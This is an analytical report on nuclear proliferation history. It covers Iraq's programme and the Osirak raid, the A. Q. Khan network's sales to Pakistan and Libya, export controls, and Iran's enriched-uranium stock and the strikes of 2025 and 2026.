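| Iraqi leadership, August 1990 | Safeguarded reactor fuel | Six months to a weapon |
| IAEA inspectors, after the war | Safeguarded reactor fuel | A device by mid or late 1991, if Iraq solved certain technical problems |
| Jafar, 1990 | Centrifuges | Enough for one bomb by 1993 or 1994 |
| Albright | Centrifuges and electromagnetic separation | Enough for two bombs by 1995 |
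| Braut-Hegghammer, in War on the Rocks | Iraq's own programme, with no invasion of Kuwait | Weapons in the mid-1990s |
| CIA, 1993 | New plants, if sanctions and inspections ended | Enough for one bomb in five to seven years |

Taking fuel that other countries had supplied would have saved Iraq perhaps two to four years. The CIA's estimate is the most informative because by 1993 inspectors had destroyed most of the plants, while some 7,000 scientists and technicians remained. Iraq still had nearly all the knowledge but, without the industry, was further from a bomb than it had been in 1990. Albright thought buying fissile material illegally could have cut the CIA's estimate to less than a year.

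The knowledge did not last indefinitely either. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) found that less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked at the company that succeeded their group. MacKenzie and Spinardi expected this kind of loss when a programme stops.

### Foreign denial or bad management

Other countries did withhold important equipment and material. France refused to sell Iraq the reactor it wanted and declined to rebuild the one it got, no one else would sell a replacement, and the search for low-enriched uranium failed. Fear of discovery also kept Iraq from asking for help. The IAEA's *Quatrième rapport unifié du Directeur général de l’Agence internationale de l’énergie atomique* (1997) reports that, according to Iraqi officials, the managers of the main programme had avoided foreign assistance because the risk of exposure far outweighed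 the technical benefit. Their explanation is weak evidence, because the same officials had just denied that Iraqi intelligence took any part in secret purchases and changed their story when inspectors showed them documents. But Braut-Hegghammer also describes Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad.

Suppliers in West Germany, Yugoslavia and Japan sold Iraq much of the machinery it wanted. Efforts to deny Iraq supplies worked for reactors and fissile material but much less well for machinery.

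Braut-Hegghammer puts more of the blame on the Iraqi state. She argues that dictators such as Saddam weaken institutions that might threaten them, and then lack the means to plan and check a complicated project. Saddam knew no nuclear science, and his scientists told him only what suited them. In 1985 they promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, but nobody would tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed an agency run by Kamel, and Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of them.

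Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. The New York Review of Books describes him as a man with no technical competence who kept announcing absurd deadlines, and whose scientists pacified him with reports he could not understand. In the autumn of 1990 he incorrectly told Saddam that Iraq was on the verge of having a nuclear weapon. Braut-Hegghammer's study also covers Libya, which did far worse. Jacques Hymans has developed a general theory about badly managed programmes.

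Fear alone cannot explain Iraq's failure to build a bomb. Beria frightened his scientists at least as much as Kamel did, and they tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Stalin's state could run enormous projects, and he put the bomb ahead of everything else. Braut-Hegghammer argued at a 2017 seminar in Vienna that Saddam never made it his top priority, according to a summary by VCDNP (2017), a non-proliferation centre there. Saddam's decision to invade Kuwait before he had the weapon fits that view.

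The programme sped up after 1987, but Kamel reorganised the work and brought in foreign help at about the same time, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The earlier years are better evidence for Braut-Hegghammer's argument that poor management held the programme back. From 1981 to 1987 Iraq had money, a published method and equipment that mostly escaped export controls, yet it still had no production plant. Foreign denial better explains why Iraq had to take such a slow route, and why it found no way to shorten it until it was ready to break safeguards openly.

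### Whether the 1981 attack helped

American and Israeli officials have often credited the raid with preventing Saddam from getting nuclear weapons. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 war, thanked the pilots for making his job easier.

Reiter thinks the raid achieved little and may have brought the bomb closer. The reactor was a poor source of plutonium, and inspectors and French technicians would probably have noticed any diversion. A much larger programme replaced it, which nobody outside Iraq was watching. Jafar told inspectors that the enrichment programme could not have gone ahead without the attack, and he dates the whole quest for weapons from the attack in his memoir, described in Arms Control Wonk's *Iraq Nuclear Scientist Publishes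 Memoir* (2005). Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) notes that the American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion also concluded that the loss of the reactor had pushed Iraq into more secret enrichment.

Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor seems to have brought Iraq's bomb program money and staff, but it can hardly have created the ambition. Saddam had spoken of an Arab atomic weapon six years earlier, and Iraqi scientists were already studying enrichment in the 1970s. Iraqi scientists have an obvious interest in presenting the program as a reply to Israeli aggression.

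Reiter thinks Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid on Osirak. Tamsett argues that the raid forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too hard to finish by 1991, and that without the raid Iraq could have spent the money on secret reactors. Reiter answers that Tamsett assumes Osirak could have produced 25 kg of plutonium a year, three times even the Israeli estimate. Iraq did plan a secret reactor in the 1980s, but probably only because it had lost Osirak, and the project never got beyond theoretical studies.

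In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) finds that the attack on the Osirak reactor set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced it onto a harder and slower technical route. Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb therefore largely depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor intact. If France had caught Iraq cheating and cut off the fuel, Iraq might well have turned to secret enrichment anyway, only later, a possibility Reiter accepts.

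Iraq's scientists had not solved the weapon design problems by 1991, and would have needed to solve them whichever material they used, so the popular claim that the raid saved the coalition from facing a nuclear Iraq that year is weak on either account. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* judges that the raid achieved Israel's immediate aim of destroying the reactor but was arguably a failure for its longer-term security.

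### How inspectors missed it

Before the war, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, twice a year. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the areas they inspected covered little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq did much of its secret work in the other buildings, which it had not declared. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, explains that governments assumed members of the treaty would keep their promises, so they asked the agency to check only the material and installations that each state declared. The inspectors carried out these checks correctly for a decade without detecting the secret programme.

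Inspectors discovered Iraq's uranium enrichment programme only because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council required Iraq to declare its nuclear assets and let the IAEA inspect any site. The first team, in May, found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. Tarmiya, supposedly a transformer factory, had an electricity supply far too large for one. Aerial photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha, and veterans of the Manhattan Project helped identify the enrichment method from pictures of the Tarmiya buildings.

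In June, while guards kept the second team waiting at the gate of a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the magnets and other equipment. Iraq admitted to enriching uranium on 7 July. It denied any work on weapons until October, after inspectors had seized a progress report on weapon design in Baghdad and spent days in a car park because Iraqi officials would not let them leave with the papers they had taken.

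The IAEA spent the next six years working out how to look for things a state had not declared. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gave the agency wider access to information and places. The agency also began using open sources, information from other governments, and dust samples that can reveal traces of enrichment.

Baute, who ran the agency's Iraq office, argues that with the powers the protocol gives, inspectors would have prevented most of the secret work in the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. This is convincing for Tuwaitha, which they already visited. At Tarmiya they would first have needed a reason to ask for access, and before 1991 the agency had only press speculation. The inspectors in Iraq later had far wider rights than the protocol gives, but they still did not learn of the crash plan until August 1995, when Kamel fled to Jordan and Iraq hurried to disclose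 it before he could.

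## Pakistan, Libya and the A. Q. Khan network

Pakistan and Libya both worked from the same family of centrifuge designs, supplied by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon about ten years after Khan stole the designs from the Netherlands. Libya bought designs from him in 1991 but had enriched no uranium when it gave up its programme in December 2003.

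### Pakistan's copy of a European centrifuge

Khan finished his doctorate in Belgium in 1972 and went to work in the Netherlands on centrifuges for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment partnership. In 1974, the year India tested a nuclear device, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and offered to come home. Christopher Clary, in a 2004 article for the Acronym Institute, dates Khan's departure to 1976, while Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, writes that Khan handed over designs in 1974 and returned in 1975. Besides the stolen designs, Khan brought a list of about 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Clary thinks the list may have been more important than the designs.

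The centrifuge designs Khan stole were not very good. Montgomery points out in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Urenco had already abandoned the machine by then, and that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also left out the reasons for the designers' choices, the kind of tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and had to redo its enrichment plans when it switched to Khan's.

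Montgomery cites an estimate by Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simpler centrifuge themselves took an average of two. That suggests the theft may have slowed Pakistan down. But the countries Kemp compares it with include Italy and Sweden, which had much stronger industry, and that probably explains at least some of the gap.

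According to Stewart, Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Khan ran the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Within about four years of Khan's return, President Zia ul-Haq had renamed the laboratory after him. A Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005) dates Pakistan's first weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium to the mid-1980s. Pakistan was therefore only about halfway to that goal when it had working centrifuges, because it still had to make them in large numbers and keep them running together.

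Dennis cites press reports that China also helped Pakistan in 1982, supplying its weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs, but he thinks this did little to speed up the programme. Nobody knows how fast the programme would have moved without China's help. Pakistan held its first tests in May 1998 in response to Indian tests earlier that month, so the date is a poor guide to when it first had a usable weapon.

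### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and its lists

Some export rules existed before Khan left the Netherlands. The Zangger Committee, a group of Non-Proliferation Treaty members, had drawn up a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment that could be exported only under IAEA safeguards. The rules did not bind suppliers outside the treaty, such as France. India was also outside the treaty, and had made its nuclear explosive with the help of a Canadian reactor supplied without safeguards.

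Ten weeks after the Indian test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger discussed a meeting of suppliers with his staff. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, West Germany and the Soviet Union. These countries and those that later joined them became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group soon agreed on a trigger list and guidelines, which the IAEA published in February 1978 on behalf of fifteen governments. Buyers had to promise not to use their purchases for explosions, and suppliers promised "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

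Stewart, drawing on newly opened British archives, argues that the group was left incomplete. Several members wanted buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities, not just the imported items, but France refused. The members also never seriously discussed dual-use goods, which are ordinary industrial products that a nuclear programme can use. After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

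Pakistan bought mainly dual-use goods. Its agents ordered individual items with legitimate uses instead of finished nuclear equipment, so the seller often needed no licence. A British official of the time said that treating every such export as suspect would badly hurt British trade, but accepting any reasonable explanation would let some of the goods reach weapons programmes. Officials who license AI chips now face the same dilemma.

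Britain was slow to respond when Pakistan ordered inverters, electrical devices found in lifts and many other machines. British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy them, and they worked out from the purchases that it was building a centrifuge plant. But they did not bring inverters under export control until 9 November 1978. Frank Allaun MP said in a parliamentary question (Hansard, 1979) that a third of the order had been shipped by then. In December 1978 the CIA reported that the "best efforts" to thwart Pakistan had not been enough, according to documents described by the Wilson Center.

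Stewart blames part of the delay on the lack of a forum, since Britain had to approach other governments one at a time. But Britain also had reasons to avoid the group. The Soviet Union was a member, and British officials feared that it would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer. France also preferred informal contacts. Annual meetings of the group might therefore have shortened the delay only a little.

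Controls worked better on large nuclear plants. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but under American pressure it told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the sale. This closed off the easiest way to get plutonium, but Pakistan was already working on enrichment. American diplomats kept focusing on reprocessing, which President Jimmy Carter regarded as the main danger, while Khan was buying centrifuge parts.

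The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 brought the suppliers back together. Iraq had bought dual-use goods and used them to make items on the trigger list, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* In 1992 the members adopted a second list, for dual-use goods such as machine tools and lasers. They also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to countries with safeguards on all their nuclear activities, a condition France now accepted. The looser rule for dual-use goods requires safeguards only for the facility or activity that will use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*.

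The group now has 48 members, and its guidelines are voluntary. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that each government decides on licences under its own laws. When a government refuses a sale, it tells the others, so that the buyer cannot simply go to a competitor.

### From buyer to seller

In the mid-1980s Khan reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. According to the Carnegie Endowment chronology, Western intelligence services seem to have missed the change completely because they assumed he was still buying for Pakistan. He sold Iran two containers of centrifuge parts for about $3 million, and later sold to North Korea.

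Historians disagree about how much Pakistan's government knew. A study reviewed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concludes that Khan acted sometimes as a government representative and sometimes as an independent businessman. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2010) event summary, Albright thinks the government had approved the centrifuge transfers to North Korea but not the sales to Libya.

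Khan's partners were mostly businessmen. The journalist Steve Coll interviewed several of them, and a Carnegie Endowment (2006) commentary on his article describes well-off Westerners who wanted money and exploited gaps in export laws. Intermediaries divided the manufacturing for Libya's order among different companies, and the IAEA eventually traced parts of the supply to 13 countries. A licensing office in any one of them would have seen at most a fragment of the order, often with a plausible civilian purpose.

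### What Libya got for its money

The best account of Libya's purchases is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), which draws on inspections, shipping records, and interviews with Libyan scientists and members of the network.

Between 1978 and 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, enough for well over 100 of the IAEA's significant quantities. For about a decade, until 1992, a foreign expert helped Libyan technicians try to develop a centrifuge, but they never got one to work.

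Khan met a senior Libyan official in January 1984 and offered to sell Libya centrifuge technology. Libya turned him down because it thought it didn't have enough scientists and industry for the project. In 1991 it bought designs and some components, but its leaders soon felt they had overpaid. The UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

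Libya went back to the network in 1995. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges of the older type and parts for another 200. Its technicians first successfully tested a single machine in October 2000. They then began to install three small cascades, which are groups of centrifuges connected so that each one enriches the uranium a little further. In April 2002, before any of the cascades was complete, Libya decided to move the equipment for security reasons.

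By then Libya had also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but the shipments contained none of the rotating parts, without which a centrifuge is useless. The country also had no plant that could turn its ore into the uranium gas that centrifuges need, and the network delivered only about 2 of the 20 tonnes of gas that the two sides had discussed.

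American officials said Libya had paid the network at least $100 million, according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004). That is about a tenth of Albright's minimum figure for Iraq's enrichment effort. One official called the deal "one-stop shopping" because it included on-site training as well as equipment.

In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and manufacture a nuclear weapon. Libya said it had done no work with them. The IAEA visited military workshops and research institutes, found no sign of such work, and concluded that Libya lacked the capability to design or make weapon components.

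| | Pakistan | Libya |
|---|---|---|
| Received centrifuge designs through Khan | 1974–76 | 1991 |
| First working centrifuge of that design | By 1978 | 2000 |
| Highly enriched uranium | Enough for a weapon by the mid-1980s | None |
| Weapon design from abroad | Reportedly from China, 1982 | From Khan's network, 2001–02 |
| Outcome | Nuclear tests in 1998 | Gave up the programme in 2003 |

The evidence is better for Libya's later purchases than for its earlier ones. The IAEA called Libya's account of the big centrifuge order "consistent" with its own findings. It called the account of the 1991 deal only "not inconsistent", meaning it had no evidence against the account but could not confirm it. Libya at first left out its pre-1995 contacts with Khan, and the agency learned of them in 2007 from members of the network. The Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*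 reports that these omissions did not suggest an attempt to keep any weapons capability.

### Why related designs had such different results

Libya appeared to have an easier task than Pakistan. Pakistan began with faulty drawings and a list of companies, while Libya had oil money and bought a more developed version of the technology, along with training and already assembled machines to learn from.

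But Pakistan had people who could find the faults in the drawings. Its atomic energy commission had its own scientists, and it kept its centrifuge group working on one design for years. Khan, who ran the project, had also seen centrifuge work at first hand. In an interview that Montgomery quotes, he said the Libyans and Iranians lacked "the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". Khan had a motive to make his sales look harmless, and he was wrong about Iran, which later built working enrichment plants. But the IAEA's findings support his claim about Libya.

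Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials and worked in archives, describes the Libyan programme in War on the Rocks. Libya educated too few scientists and engineers, so it hired foreigners, including many Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during the 1977 conflict between Libya and Egypt. Libyan scientists often did not come to work, and the regime could not easily dismiss them because it had no replacements. Telephones and photocopiers did not work. Staff left expensive laboratory equipment in its packaging because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would ruin it. The pipes of the Soviet-built research reactor clogged with sand because nobody could filter the cooling water.

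She blames Muammar Gaddafi's style of government, as she blames Saddam's for Iraq's delays. Saddam weakened his state's institutions, but Gaddafi did more damage by dismantling most of Libya's in the 1970s. According to VCDNP, she also thinks neither leader ever made the weapon his top priority.

Pakistan's programme also had management problems. Montgomery describes damaging rivalry between its enrichment and plutonium groups and almost no oversight of Khan. A disorderly programme can therefore still build a bomb if the country has enough trained people and lets them keep working. Pakistan also had a much stronger motive than Libya. It had lost a war to India in 1971, and India had then tested a nuclear device. Montgomery thinks Gaddafi, by contrast, may have wanted his programme partly as a bargaining chip.

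Foreign help may have held Libya back. A country that buys finished parts does not learn to make them, and it has to wait when the supplier fails to deliver. Libya did not buy a precision workshop for its centrifuge programme until late 2001. Dennis thinks even if Khan had delivered everything he promised, Libya would have been "held hostage by its supplier" for the skills to use it. Pakistan also depended on foreign companies, but it assembled the parts itself and learned by doing it.

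This evidence cannot isolate one cause of Libya's failure, because the country was short of trained people, industry and competent management at the same time, and worked under an embargo for part of the 1990s. But its equipment cannot have been the main problem, since technicians had worked on centrifuges with a foreign expert for about a decade before Khan's first delivery and had produced nothing.

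### What export controls achieved

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that controls on technology have lost most of their power. He studied centrifuge development in some twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled materials. He told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and gave Libya as his main example of a country that lacked this knowledge. He argues that governments should concentrate on why states want the weapons.

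Kemp's argument fits Pakistan better than it might seem. Controls did not stop Pakistan in the 1970s, when the technology was harder to make than it is now. They may have delayed it, though nobody has measured by how much. The argument is weaker as a case against controls in general, because few countries that want a bomb are as capable as Italy or Sweden. Kemp accepts that technical barriers add to the difficulties of badly run states. Libya could not make the parts, so it had to buy them, and controls made buying slow, expensive and risky.

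The greatest benefit was probably that foreign purchases exposed weapons programs. In 1976 a few inverters revealed Pakistan's plans to Britain. Montgomery reports that American and British intelligence agencies knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, and that they followed one set of parts from the factory. In October 2003 the authorities seized those parts from a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. Montgomery concludes that the network's sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall, because its customers all used the same parts and each sale therefore gave other governments clues about the rest.

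That is convincing for Libya, but harder to accept for Pakistan, which built its bomb with Khan's centrifuges, or for Iran. The exposure was also late and incomplete. Khan had been selling for well over a decade before anyone shut the network down. *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*, an account of the Swiss prosecution of three members of one family, describes their help to Libya as almost invisible to the authorities for years, until Libya gave up its weapons program. Much of what the intelligence agencies did learn came from infiltrating the network, not from the licensing system.

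Stricter national rules made some difference to where the network bought its goods. The UK Parliament's *Quadripartite Select Committee Written Evidence* notes that Khan's network did not use Britain as a direct supplier, although Iraq had, and suggests that tighter controls after the Gulf War were the reason. But the network found manufacturers elsewhere, including a factory in Malaysia. In 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members' laws should require a licence for any item, listed or not, that may be intended for a nuclear explosive. This "catch-all" rule closes a gap in the lists, but an exporter or official still has to suspect the buyer.

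### Why Libya gave up, and what it got

Libya announced that it was abandoning its programme on 19 December 2003, two months after the seizure of the ship. American officials presented the decision as a result of the invasion of Iraq that March. Libyan officials resented this. Braut-Hegghammer points out in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* that Libya had offered to discuss the programme in the 1990s and began the final talks before the invasion. Gaddafi's advisers wanted an end to the sanctions that were hurting the oil industry. The seizure and the invasion may have hurried a decision that was already close.

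Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 disagreed about what they had given up. Some said there had not been much of a programme and that Libya got a good deal. Others, including Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the head of the programme, said it had been five years from the nuclear threshold. Braut-Hegghammer calls that estimate unrealistic. Pakistan, with a better workforce, needed at least six years to get from its first working centrifuges to enough enriched uranium for a weapon, so Libya would have had to match Pakistan's pace from 2000 onwards to meet the estimate.

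Libya asked for a security guarantee but did not get one. The economic benefits were also smaller than its officials had expected, and by 2005 many of them felt cheated. In 2011 NATO aircraft supported an uprising in which rebels killed Gaddafi. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* describes how the leaders of Iran and North Korea have since cited Libya as a reason not to disarm. But Libya's few incomplete cascades could not have deterred NATO in 2011, and by Braut-Hegghammer's account the programme was unlikely to have produced a weapon by then. A government with a real arsenal may still see Libya's experience as a reason to keep it.

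### Designs that nobody could recall

Libya's hardware was easy to remove, and in March 2004 American officials showed reporters some of it at Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project had enriched uranium. The IAEA put Libya's weapon documents under seal outside the country. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, received a pardon and spent years under house arrest. Several governments prosecuted his partners.

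The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on. It included material on centrifuges and, "more disturbing", on weapon design. Members of the network had a substantial amount of information about making a weapon, some of it on their computers. Dawn's *Network used net to diffuse knowhow* (2008) observed that this gave a potentially unlimited number of clients, whether governments or individuals, access to the information.

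In Libya, the IAEA counted centrifuges and checked them against shipping records. It could not account for files in the same way, because copying a file leaves the original in place and may leave no record. The agency could establish what Libya had received, but not how many other copies of the files existed or who had them.

No new customer is publicly known to have built an enrichment plant or a weapon from the files since the network collapsed, though a secret programme could exist. Libya's experience suggests that the files alone would be of little use to a country without engineers and factories. They would be more useful to a country like Pakistan in the 1970s, which had people who could correct flawed drawings. Such a country would now have better drawings to start from than Pakistan did.

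## Iran's nuclear programme and the strikes of 2025 and 2026

Iran, like Libya, bought centrifuge parts from the Khan network, but it got much further with them. By June 2025 it had three working enrichment plants and a stock of uranium enriched close to weapons grade. It did not have a bomb, and American intelligence agencies thought it was not building one. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month and went to war with Iran in February 2026. The strikes wrecked the plants, but nobody outside Iran can say where all the uranium is.

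### From secret weapons work to 60% uranium

Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974. But it hid its main enrichment plant, at Natanz in central Iran, until opposition groups revealed it in 2002 (Ynetnews, *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026).

Iran also had an organised project to develop a warhead. According to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, American intelligence agencies and the IAEA both say the project stopped in 2003. Israel and some outside experts contend that Iran secretly kept important parts of it. They are referring to SPND, a defence research organisation that many analysts regard as the project's successor. The IAEA never resolved the matter. In May 2025 it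 still listed nuclear material and activities that Iran had failed to declare, and complained of limited cooperation.

The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006, and the council imposed sanctions when Iran refused to stop certain nuclear work. A 2015 agreement suspended the sanctions. In return, Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, about the level of ordinary power reactor fuel, and to accept strict inspections. President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018 and brought back American sanctions. Iran then built up its stock of highly enriched uranium, as Middle East Eye's *US intel says war on Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear* (2026) describes. This sequence suggests that the agreement had been holding the programme back, though Iran chose how far to go once free of the limits.

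In February 2021 Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had signed but never ratified, and stopped telling the IAEA about new plants at the design stage. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. As a result, for more than five years, starting long before the strikes, the IAEA has not known how many centrifuges Iran has.

Iran says its programme is peaceful, and its late supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. But power reactors do not need uranium enriched to 60%, and no other Non-Proliferation Treaty member without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated it.

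### What the stock amounts to

The IAEA estimated in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. All but 834.4 kg was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich, and the table covers only the hexafluoride. The last two columns are calculated from the IAEA's figures and its significant quantities. They are upper limits, because the agency gives each enrichment level as "up to" a percentage.

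| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 (kg) | Significant quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 | 4.0 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 | 1.5 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 | 10.6 |

Governments worry most about the uranium in the last row. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6), which is between 10 and 11 significant quantities of 25 kg each. News reports usually describe this as "ten bombs", but Iran would still have to enrich the uranium to weapons grade and make the weapons.

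The 60% material was less than 5% of the hexafluoride by weight. In the IAEA's "effective kilograms", which weight uranium by the square of its enrichment, it made up 159 of about 182, or 87%. That share fairly reflects the danger it posed, since nearly all the work of enriching it to weapons grade was already done.

Iran had the material, the plants and people who had once worked on a warhead, but it seems not to have decided to build a weapon. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that "Iran is not building a nuclear weapon". When reporters asked Trump about this during the June strikes, he replied that he did not care what she had said, according to The Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle East policy.

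*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) offers an account of Iran's reasoning. At first, Iran's ability to build a bomb seems to have made the United States more cautious in responding to attacks by Iran's regional allies. As Iran's other military strengths eroded during 2024, its leaders came to see the nuclear option as more valuable, but also thought that openly threatening to build a bomb might invite an attack. So they quietly advanced their weapons research while trying to lower tensions, and did not rush to build a bomb. This is compatible with Gabbard's statement, because a government can study weapons without building one.

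In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, latent states were less likely than others to become targets of military disputes. Iran is a clear exception, even though it had more enriched uranium than any latent state needs to make a threat to build a bomb credible. One case does not overturn an average, but it suggests that being close to a bomb gives little protection once an enemy believes it can destroy the programme and accept the consequences.

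### What the bombing destroyed

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran that morning and kept bombing until 24 June. On 22 June the United States joined the attack, striking Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow. American aircraft dropped 12 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain.

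The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants then known to be running. The IAEA counted seven affected facilities that held nuclear material, including the plant that converts uranium into hexafluoride, as well as an unfinished reactor. Thirteen other declared facilities were not affected. The bombing also destroyed the above-ground centrifuge factories, and satellite images from the summer of 2026 showed no clear sign that Iran was rebuilding them. The Pentagon estimated that the attack had set Iran back by up to two years, although Trump said it had "obliterated" the programme.

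The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, while negotiations were under way. American and Iranian officials had held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, with the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, there to advise on inspections, and had planned technical discussions for the following week. Critics quoted by Scientific American pointed to reports of progress in the talks and called the war "not justifiable on nonproliferation grounds".

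*Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, contrasts the war of 2026 with the much narrower American strikes of 2025. The 2025 strikes hit a few nuclear sites, while those of 28 February 2026 targeted Iran's leaders, armed forces and missile factories as well as what remained of the nuclear programme. The opening attack killed Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him.

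There were few intact nuclear plants left to bomb. Using satellite images, the IAEA identified damage to the entrance buildings of the underground plant at Natanz, much heavier damage to the heavy water plant at Khondab, and damage to a structure about 350 metres from the working power reactor at Bushehr. The attackers put more effort into places where Iran might have designed or made weapon parts. The Jerusalem Post reports that analysts of satellite images found little new damage to the enrichment plants but a series of strikes on suspected weapons development sites.

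Both campaigns also killed specialists. An Israeli ambassador told reporters that the June 2025 strikes had killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, nine of them in the first attacks, according to CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program*. This count comes from the government that carried out the strikes. The ambassador described the scientists as experts in chemistry, engineering and nuclear physics whose research could have contributed to a weapon. WHMI's *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm uranium expertise reaching black market* names several of the dead, including Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, Akbar Motallebizadeh and Said Borji, who were all linked to weapons work and killed in 2025, and Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND, who was killed in 2026.

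The enriched uranium is probably the most important part of the programme to have survived the strikes. Iran kept much of its uranium enriched to 60% in tunnels at Isfahan, which analysts think are too deep for American bombs to reach. The IAEA believes about half of that stock was there. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group run by the former inspector David Albright, estimates the share at roughly 60 to 65%, with most of the rest at Fordow and Natanz.

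Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* lists two important sites that were not attacked in June 2025. One is a complex under a mountain near Natanz, known as Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran announced in 2020 as a centrifuge factory. Construction continued after the first strikes, but in August 2026 experts doubted that the complex was operating yet. Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb it but had not done so.

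### How long a bomb would take

Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb have always differed because, as with Japan, they measure different things. Before the June 2025 war, Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, thought Iran could build a device in 15 days, while American agencies thought it would take months. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains that the Israelis meant a crude device, whereas American analysts tend to count the time for a weapon that Iran could test and deliver.

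The most detailed American figures come from the Reuters report of May 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. Before June 2025, the agencies thought Iran could probably enrich enough uranium and build a bomb in three to six months. After the June strikes, they estimated it would take about nine months to a year. Two months into the second war, they had not changed that estimate.

The Institute for Science and International Security published a very different assessment the same week. According to *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), the institute found that the strikes had hit nine to 12 sites linked to weapons development and destroyed at least six. It thought Iran had a low chance of completing a weapon even with one to two years to try. It also said the American estimate did not fit the destruction visible in satellite images.

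| Who made the estimate | When | What Iran would have at the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mossad | Before June 2025 | A crude device | 15 days |
| US intelligence | Before June 2025 | A bomb | Three to six months |
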